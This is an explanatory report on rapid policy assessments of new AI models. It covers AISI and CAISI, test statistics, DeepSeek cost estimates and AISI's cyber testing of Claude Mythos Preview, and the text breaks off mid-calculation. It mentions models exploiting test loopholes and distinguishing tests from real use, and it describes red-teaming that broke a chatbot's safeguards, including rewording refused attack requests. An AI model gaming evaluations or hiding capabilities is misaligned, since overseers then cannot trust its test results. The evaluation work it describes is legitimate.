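# Rapid technical assessments of new AI capabilities and their use in policy

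## What a rapid assessment is and who produces it

A rapid assessment is a technical judgement of a new AI model's capability, cost or risk, made days or weeks after the model's release or a claim about it. Most concern a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Small teams in governments, research groups or policy institutes write these assessments for officials and funders who must make decisions before there is a scientific literature on the model.

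AI sometimes advances fast and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to weigh the benefits and risks of an advance without much evidence about it. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), says that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Suppose a company announces that its new model can break into corporate networks. A ministry can restrict the model that week with little evidence beyond the company's claim. If it waits for careful studies, three competitors may have released equally capable models by the time the studies are finished.

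A rapid assessment can reach the ministry in week two, but it will be weaker than the careful study, and people disagree about how much weight such evidence should carry. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favour a permissive standard in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argue that medicine can insist on randomised trials because its science is mature, but the science of AI evaluation is not, so policymakers should also use simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison. That seems right, but it only works if the officials know how weak their evidence is.

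### Where the idea came from

Before the current institutes existed, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build their own permanent capacity to measure AI systems repeatedly over time. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, and the two considered this too ad hoc and too slow. They pointed out that even when an expert panel is the right tool, someone has to monitor AI continuously to know when to convene one. Without permanent capacity, they predicted, new systems would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and companies would fund measurement schemes that served their own interests.

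One part of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal looks dated. They imagined officials testing products already on the market, with only an ordinary customer's access, but today's institutes rely heavily on pre-deployment access, which is a company's permission to test a model before its release.

Britain's government acted first, setting up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year and recalled that the pace of development surprised "even" them. In November 2023 the taskforce became a permanent institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

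### Estimates, tests and reviews

Rapid assessments come in three kinds, and they need very different resources.

A desk estimate uses only published documents and known hardware figures. If a company discloses that it trained a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days, the run took 720,000 chip-hours and, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, cost about $1.4 million. One analyst can do this in an afternoon without asking anyone's permission. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark recommended reading the papers, working out how much computing a result took, and roughly estimating what it cost. Errors usually come from what the company left out, such as failed runs or salaries, rather than from the arithmetic.

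In a test run, a team gives the model tasks and scores what it does. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists methods that include automatically graded question sets, simulated computer networks that the model tries to attack, and studies that compare people who have AI help with people who do not. A computer can get through a question set overnight, but a study with human participants seldom fits into a rapid assessment because the team has to recruit them first.

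A fast review summarises what existing studies support, in a form that a busy official can use, and involves no new testing. It has to skip most of the checking that goes into a slower review such as the yearly *International AI Safety Report*. Planning for the report's 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. More than 30 people wrote it, and drafts went to outside specialists, then to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society.

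### From trigger to briefing

A rapid assessment starts with a release, a leak or a claim. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters and run it, so testers could study it without the company's help. Testing a closed model requires the company's cooperation, and testers usually reach the model over a network connection that the company controls. AISI tests models this way, using checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A checkpoint may have different safeguards from the version later released to customers.

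The assessors then run the model on tests, which must already exist. AISI usually has each model attempt each task ten times, because a model can fail at a task it completed on an earlier attempt.

Somebody then has to look for errors, and haste threatens this step most. A score counts final answers, which can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that may book a flight correctly but make a huge mistake along the way, which only someone reading the whole record of steps would notice. Models also exploit loopholes in tests, and Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

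The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) dated its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight system at its release, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and, in cyber skills, to Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Those comparisons imply a capability lag (the number of months by which one group of models trails another) of about six months overall and four in cyber. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, released the public version on 17 July.

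Officials may get the results before the public does, or get results that are never made public. The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

Three weeks is enough only because AISI did most of the work long before. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, covering more than 30 systems in its first two years. For its biology and chemistry tests, it wrote two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each and had people with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them to provide a human score for comparison. For tests in which a model writes laboratory instructions, it developed a ten-point marking scheme, then carried out some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check whether the marks were valid. Its red team, the staff who simulate attacks on AI systems, has an algorithm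 that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts. With these tools ready, the team broke through the safeguards of a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours, and in April 2026 the institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after its announcement.

However, a team can quickly answer only the questions it thought of in advance. *The Closing Window* (2026), which calls for governments to track AI capabilities, concedes that work on threat models is still at an early stage and that the available tests often miss important capabilities.

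### How to read a test result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. On one benchmark, AISI's biology question set, human experts scored 38%. A model that scores 50% has outperformed them on those questions, but this does not show that it could do their jobs.

The score also depends on the harness (AISI calls it a "scaffold"), the software that provides the model's tools, memory handling, prompts and retry rules. A model asked to repair a faulty program has to guess if it can only read and write text, but if the harness lets it run the program and read the error messages, it can try again until the program works. Two teams using different harnesses can therefore publish very different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

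Choosing the harness is part of elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. If a model refuses a blunt request to attack a test server, one tester may record a failure, while a more patient tester rewords the request and sees the attack succeed. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed in a test and what it can do with better elicitation. AI Security Institute staff acknowledge that they may underestimate models' maximum capabilities because they often cannot fine-tune the models, do not give them the maximum computing power, and do not always build a special harness. The result of a quick test is best read as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, unless the model cheated or had seen the answers in training.

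A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may read and write in one attempt, and so how long it can work. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. If a model stops at step 15, you can't tell from the score alone whether it was stuck or had run out of budget.

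Finally there is the 95% interval, a range that expresses the statistical uncertainty of an estimate. AISI's published method for the underlying error is simple. Take the model's success rate on each task (three successes in ten attempts make 0.3), compute the standard deviation of those rates, and divide by the square root of the number of tasks:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of tasks)

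The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. If a model averages 50% on 25 tasks, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error is 40 ÷ √25 = 8 points and the interval runs from roughly 34% to 66%. A rival model that scores 60% might be no better. With 100 tasks, the interval shrinks to between 42% and 58%. Running the same 25 tasks more often would help much less, because the standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of tasks, not attempts. A team in a hurry can always add attempts but may not have the months it takes to write good new tasks.

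AISI found, for example, that non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the help was real but its size is quite uncertain. A confidence interval doesn't account for faults in the test itself, so if the marking scheme is too generous, the whole range is too high.

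### Who does the work

Outside government, the most frequently mentioned tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit. It is known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. AISI borrowed the method for its own cyber tests. METR examines some models before release by arrangement with the developers. The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or skip their evaluations altogether, as the Associated Press noted.

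Epoch AI, a research institute, gathers data on models, chips and benchmark scores, and much of its quick work consists of desk estimates. Policy institutes more often turn existing findings into advice. They include RAND, a large non-profit that has long done research for the US government, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Few people do this work. For example, RAND was among the reviewers of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and an Epoch AI researcher was in its writing group.

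The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the best equipped of the government bodies. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has no regulatory power, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives it a short route to ministers. The institute claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches", whereas The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. These accounts could both be true if companies share safety plans and early checkpoints but not their training methods.

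Its American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which would give CAISI some thirty people in Washington and San Francisco. Its remit is broad for a team of that size. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the remit covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign systems.

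CAISI has had more difficulty publishing its assessments than getting access to models. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. White House officials then had the announcement taken down, and in June they told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued internally, and the GLM-5.2 report still appeared in July, but by November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing research and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report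 informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that findings could be softened to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre influence and money.

Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a "measurement body" might not fully connect to the parts of government that make decisions. CAISI comes close to this. It has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, Transformer reported, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to them.

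## Estimating what DeepSeek-R1 cost, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Anyone could download it, and on benchmarks it roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60.

Investors sold technology shares. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, they worried that DeepSeek's low-cost models could threaten established leaders such as the chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if a good model needed much less hardware. The widely reported training cost was about $6 million, and American companies were using far more computing power. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours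 (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) to train a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better than DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1. That is eleven times what DeepSeek reported, and Meta had better chips.

Officials in Washington worried instead about export controls. The US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to keep Chinese companies behind, but DeepSeek had nearly caught up using the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the restrictions then in force. Either the restrictions were failing or DeepSeek was hiding something, and many people suspected that it had understated its costs.

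### What the $6 million covered

The figure predates R1 and comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published in December 2024 with V3, the general-purpose model it then trained further to make R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3. Nearly all of them (2.664 million) went to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Another 119,000 went to extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 to post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

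The $2 is an assumed rental price. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it was probably never billed $5.6 million. The technical report also states that the total excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which engineers remove or change one part of a design to see whether it matters. V3's post-training used an early model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and 5,000 GPU-hours is probably too few to cover the cost of making that model.

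So the $6 million was what it would have cost to rent the hardware for one successful training run of R1's predecessor. DeepSeek had said so in its report, but the headlines left that qualification out.

### Checking the pre-training figure

Epoch AI tested whether DeepSeek could have trained V3 as cheaply as it claimed. It started with DeepSeek's statement that 2,048 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

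180,000 × 14.8 ≈ 2.66 million GPU-hours

2.66 million × $2 ≈ $5.3 million

This merely repeats DeepSeek's multiplication, so the agreement proves nothing. The better check works from the model's size to the number of arithmetic operations that training must have required:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. V3 has 671 billion, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. The 6 is a standard approximation of the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

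The next step is to compare this total with the most the chips could have done. Epoch AI put an H800's peak speed at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 2,048 of them could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a 55-day run. DeepSeek used around 23% of that maximum. If the company had claimed a tenth of the GPU-hours, the chips would have needed to run at more than twice their peak speed, and the claim would have been obviously false. A rate of 23% is ordinary, and the newsletter concluded that DeepSeek's costs were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

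The likely reason was communication between chips. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over many chips, which had to exchange data constantly. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, just sending each token to its experts would have taken more than 11 days if all the data had gone over the slower network, and the other exchanges would have multiplied that several times. DeepSeek reduced the delay by having the chips calculate while data was in transit and by keeping experts that often work together close to each other.

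Anyone can confirm the model's size from the files that DeepSeek published, but this check also relies on the company's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, which outsiders can't verify. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text in the same number of GPU-hours, the rate would be about 45%, which isn't obviously impossible. If it had understated the text and the hours in the same proportion, the calculation would give the same rate as it does now.

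*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) starts instead from a common rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For 671 billion parameters that gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to DeepSeek's figure. The paper's general formulas then predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million GPU-hours, again close. But its dollar estimate is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes cheaper computing. GPU-hours are therefore the safer number to quote, since a different price assumption can double the dollar figure for the same computation.

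Some sceptics thought the operation count was too low for a model as good as V3. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing and did worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed this to V3's better design, which seems reasonable, because the computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that it falls fourfold each year, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested tenfold. People often compared V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. Over seven months, those rates imply a fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.8 for any developer.

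### Estimating the step from V3 to R1

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the kinds of answer that succeed. At each step the model writes several answers to each question in a batch. Software scores the answers, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running a program against tests. The software then compares each score with the average for that question and adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better answers.

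The January paper on R1 gave no cost for any of this. Epoch AI had to build an estimate from the parts:

operations = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³

The final number is 8 instead of 6 because V3's attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, uses an unusual amount of arithmetic. At this length, writing a token takes about four operations per parameter instead of two, and learning from it takes another four.

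The result is roughly a fifth of the operations used in pre-training. If the chips worked as efficiently as they did in pre-training, reinforcement learning cost about $1 million.

Epoch AI took the number of training steps and the average answer length from charts in DeepSeek's paper. It took the batch size, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, from an earlier DeepSeek project, and nobody outside the company knew whether R1's training had used the same settings. Epoch AI called this the biggest source of uncertainty and noted that if the real number was 512 questions, the operations would halve to about 3 × 10²³ and the cost to about $500,000. R1 also went through a second round of reinforcement learning, which could have doubled the cost. Epoch AI kept its estimate of $1 million for everything after V3 and considered it about equally likely to be too high or too low.

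It also tried to check the estimate against DeepSeek's prices. The formula implies that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during training. These would cost $2.2 million at DeepSeek's normal price of $1.10 per million tokens, and about $600,000 at its discounted price, which is the right order of magnitude. However, the 2 trillion figure depends on the same borrowed batch size, so this check could not have exposed a mistake in that batch size.

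### What DeepSeek disclosed in September

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper published in Nature on 17 September, gives the cost in its supplementary material as $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. A longer version of the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks this down. The first round of reinforcement learning, which produced a preliminary model called R1-Zero, took 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at the usual $2 per GPU-hour. Creating example answers for later training took 5,000 GPU-hours ($10,000), and the remaining training of R1 took 41,000 ($82,000).

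The January estimate was therefore about 3.4 times too high, which seems respectable for a calculation from public documents. But DeepSeek also published the settings for R1-Zero, so the steps behind the estimate can be checked too.

| First round of reinforcement learning | January estimate | DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
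| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost | about $1 million | $202,000 |
| Cost per thousand answers | about $1.90 | about $38 |

The estimate assumed a batch size (the number of answers per step) 128 times as large as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek ran somewhat more steps than the estimate assumed, so the estimate's total number of answers was too high by a factor of about 99. If everything else in the formula had been right, the first round would have cost about $10,000.

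It cost $202,000, because each answer cost about twenty times what the estimate implied. Both calculations use the same price per GPU-hour, so the difference must come from longer answers or from chips doing little useful arithmetic much of the time. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, the chips achieved only about 1% of their peak speed. If the answers were twice as long, the rate was still only about 3%. In January the newsletter had considered a rate of 5%, which by its estimates would have made reinforcement learning as expensive as pre-training, but dismissed it as unrealistic.

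DeepSeek doesn't report how much of the time its chips were in use, but *DeepSeek-R1* suggests why they might have been idle. The system alternates between writing answers, scoring them and adjusting the model, and it moves models out of the chips' memory after most of these phases. Running programs to score code is slow. A few very long answers can also hold up a batch, and DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, then twice that towards the end of training.

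The batch size explains why the estimate was too high, but the low efficiency offset most of the error, so comparing only the two totals makes the method look more accurate than it was. If Epoch AI had learned only the true batch size in January, it would probably have published a figure for this round that was twenty times too low. It correctly identified which input to distrust, but the example it gave was a factor of two.

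The mistake mattered little for policy. Adding V3's $5.6 million to DeepSeek's later figure gives a total of about $5.9 million for R1, compared with the January estimate of a little over $6 million. By either estimate, adding reasoning cost much less than training the base model.

Like the original $6 million, the $294,000 can be mistaken for the full cost of development. It excludes V3, the model on which R1 was built, and the trials that DeepSeek ran beforehand on a smaller model. DeepSeek reported the figure itself, and peer review does not include an audit of computing logs. GPU-hours also do not measure help from other developers' models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* mentions reports that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, which could have saved resources. DeepSeek acknowledges that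 some web pages in V3's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says it did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pre-training.

### A fleet worth $1.6 billion

On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues at the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They put the company's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They called the $6 million figure "wrong" and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the cost of the whole product.

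DeepSeek and Epoch AI estimated what one training run used, while SemiAnalysis estimated what a company needs to be able to carry out such a run. The estimates can both be correct, although many readers took SemiAnalysis's as a refutation of DeepSeek's. SemiAnalysis's estimate includes failed ideas, months of experiments, and chips unrelated to V3, because DeepSeek shared the fleet with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which used some of it for trading. A fleet of 50,000 chips could supply V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours in 56 hours, and the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek says it used would be about 4% of the fleet.

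The larger number is more useful to an official who wants to know whether a small start-up could repeat DeepSeek's work, because the start-up would have to pay for its own failed experiments. The smaller number is better for estimating how many smuggled chips someone would need to train a model like V3.

Readers can't check the larger number. Patel and colleagues write that they "believe" DeepSeek has 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, and refer to SemiAnalysis's separate Accelerator Model for details. The rest of the post is behind a paywall. The post doesn't explain how the firm counted chips in another company's scattered data centres, or how the $1.6 billion relates to its other statement that DeepSeek's hardware spending was well above $500 million. SemiAnalysis may well have good sources in the supply chain, but readers can't examine its fleet estimate for errors, whereas they could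 find the weak point in Epoch AI's estimate the day it appeared.

One of SemiAnalysis' inferences could later be tested, and it was wrong if DeepSeek's later figures are accurate. Patel and colleagues noticed that the January R1 paper omitted the amount of computing used. They argued that DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because the true amount would show that the company had more chips than it had suggested. They expected the artificial training examples in particular to have needed a lot of computing. DeepSeek later reported using 5,000 GPU-hours to create those examples, out of 147,000 for everything after V3. That total is about 5% of what V3 took.

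### Opposite lessons for export controls

By the end of January, researchers had drawn opposite conclusions about US controls on chip exports. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that DeepSeek showed the limits of the controls, since scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of the chips they had. Lennart Heim of RAND thought it was too early to call the controls a failure. DeepSeek had trained on chips it could buy before the US tightened its rules, and he expected a shortage of computing power to hurt the company later, when it wanted to run more experiments and serve more users.

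Heim's point about timing is hard to refute. By January 2025 Chinese developers could no longer legally buy the H800, so a model trained on H800s provides little evidence about the effect of the rules in force at that time. Patel and colleagues also identified the delay in the controls as the key reason DeepSeek had been able to build such a large fleet of chips.

There is some evidence for Villasenor's mechanism too. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed, and much of V3's engineering reduces this traffic. This shows that DeepSeek found ways around a handicap, but not that it would have done worse without one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently didn't think it would have. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips, though he has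 an interest in getting the bans lifted.

Later work disagreed less than the January argument would suggest. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concluded that even the most effective hardware controls could not completely halt progress, which a supporter of the controls could accept. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argued that controls could still play a critical role but would at best slow China down. It said even that would happen only if the US prevented large-scale smuggling and if Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC failed to produce a good substitute for Nvidia's chips.

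The main disagreement is about how much the controls delay DeepSeek and whether that delay justifies their drawbacks. Neither the $6 million figure nor the $1.6 billion figure helps much to resolve it. An Epoch AI analyst's best guess, from comparing base models, was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American laboratories by about six months in how efficiently its software used computing power, but this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. Outsiders could test the models, as CAISI later did, but nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

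### Which estimates officials cited

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China announced *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report that described the company as a serious threat to national security, in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee suspected that DeepSeek had got round export controls, and it needed an estimate of how many chips the company had. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the lawmakers used information from SemiAnalysis to say that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, with thousands of H20s on order. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* also attributes the 60,000 figure to SemiAnalysis.

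In its January post, SemiAnalysis had given a figure of 50,000 Hopper chips. The extra 10,000 are probably the older A100s, mentioned separately in the post, that High-Flyer bought in 2021 before any restrictions. If so, a sixth of the total did not need to be smuggled. SemiAnalysis had also been more tentative, writing that it believed DeepSeek had "access to around" 50,000 chips, shared with a hedge fund. Press accounts of the committee's report said that DeepSeek had or used "at least" 60,000.

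Alongside the report, the committee's leaders asked Nvidia for information about customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's export rules to the letter. The committee cited the newsletter's estimate in support of a case that also rested on user data flowing to China, censorship and allegedly stolen technology. The evidence doesn't show that the estimate triggered the inquiry, or that a lower count would have changed the committee's conclusions.

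The committee's next step suggests that it wouldn't have. On 28 January 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2026). His letter cited the small training run instead of the large fleet of chips that the committee had treated as grounds for suspicion in April 2025. He argued that Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek to train V3 in only 2.788 million GPU-hours, and that this had undermined the controls. On that basis he asked for strict enforcement of the rules on a newer chip, the H200.

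The letter cites neither Epoch AI nor SemiAnalysis, and attributes the 2.788 million figure to Nvidia's internal records. The sentence it quotes from those records appears word for word, after a short opening phrase, in the summary of *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Nvidia's staff most likely copied it from there, so the records probably don't provide the outside confirmation that DeepSeek's figure had always lacked.

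## Testing Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided against a general release because the model was so good at hacking. In the system card, a technical document published with the model, Anthropic claimed that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. About 50 companies got access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. They were supposed to repair their software before other AI developers had similar models. Analysts had been able to check DeepSeek's costs from published documents, but most people without access to Mythos had to rely on Anthropic's claims until 13 April, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provided results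 from a government tester.

### How long AISI had the model

AISI had started testing before the six days began, though it hasn't given a start date. In a post the following month, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it described the April work as pre-deployment testing. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* also mentions early access.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that government organisations had tested the model, and it summarised the results of an unnamed outside tester who had worked with an "early snapshot". In that tester's work, Mythos was the first model to complete a certain simulated attack on a corporate network. It failed at a simulation involving industrial equipment, and it was still improving when it reached the token limit. AISI later reported all of these results, which suggests that it was the unnamed tester.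 The only difference is that Anthropic estimated that the network attack would take an expert over 10 hours, while AISI estimated 20.

The unnamed tester was probably AISI. If so, it already had its main findings on 7 April and needed the following six days only to publish them. Anthropic's staff first got an early version of the model on 24 February, so AISI presumably had at most six weeks to test it.

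AISI can't count on getting early access. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that AISI did not get the model before launch. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". This may have been an exception, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before.

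### Comparing Mythos with older models

AISI has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with security puzzles and later with simulated networks. It kept the old puzzles, so it could put Mythos on the same chart as models going back to November 2022. Without the earlier scores, AISI could have reported that Mythos solved many difficult puzzles, but not whether a model from the previous autumn could do the same.

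In these "capture-the-flag" puzzles, the tester hides a piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it finds the text. AISI sorts the puzzles into four levels. AISI reported the 73% score below, and The Decoder read the approximate scores off AISI's charts.

| Puzzle level | Token budget per attempt | Mythos Preview's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 2.5 million | about 95% |
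| Apprentice | 2.5 million | about 85% |
| Practitioner | 50 million | about 93% |
| Expert | 50 million | 73% |

Mythos did better on practitioner puzzles than on the easier apprentice ones, most likely because the practitioner level had twenty times the token budget. Scores are therefore comparable between models at the same level, but not between levels with different budgets.

Mythos did about as well as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the two easiest levels, so testing with only those puzzles would have shown little change. The expert puzzles were more useful, because no model had completed any of them before April 2025 and Mythos still failed about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also tested Mythos on 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of similar puzzles. Mythos solved every challenge on all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer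 informative.

### The simulated network attack

A puzzle tests one skill at a time, whereas AISI's 32-step network attack, "The Last Ones", requires a model to work through many machines until it controls the whole network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

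AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. The comparison with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 looks fair, because all three models had ten attempts with the same limit. Some older models had only five attempts with that limit, so their averages are less reliable.

Mythos failed at AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an organisation with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial part. As AISI pointed out, this failure isn't evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

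### What 3 out of 10 can show

Ten attempts is a small sample, and AISI's result could plausibly have come from a model with a true success rate as low as 15% or as high as 50%. At 15%, a model would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least three times in ten attempts. At 50%, it would have about a 17% chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

AISI gave no 95% interval for the 3 out of 10, but anyone can calculate one. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples:

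interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate (0.3), n is the number of attempts (10), and z is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. This gives:

(0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384 = 0.11 to 0.60

The true success rate could thus be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

The simpler method of adding and subtracting two standard errors doesn't work when a model never succeeds. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, so this method would give an interval from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that success was impossible. The Wilson formula gives 0% to 28%. That overlaps with the interval for Mythos, so the number of completed attacks is weak evidence that Mythos is better than Opus 4.6.

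All ten attempts were also on the same network, and repeating one task reveals less than trying new ones. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos made 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the attempts largely measured the same thing repeatedly. Anthropic ran the test again without those two flaws, and Mythos still did better than earlier models.

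### Why the average number of steps is more informative

When AISI counts only completed attacks, an attempt that stops at step 31 scores the same as one that stops at step 3. The average number of steps reflects how far each attempt got, so it gives more information from the same ten attempts.

It also allows a rough check on where the lead over Opus 4.6 came from. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total. The three complete attacks account for 96 of them (3 × 32), which leaves 124 for the other seven:

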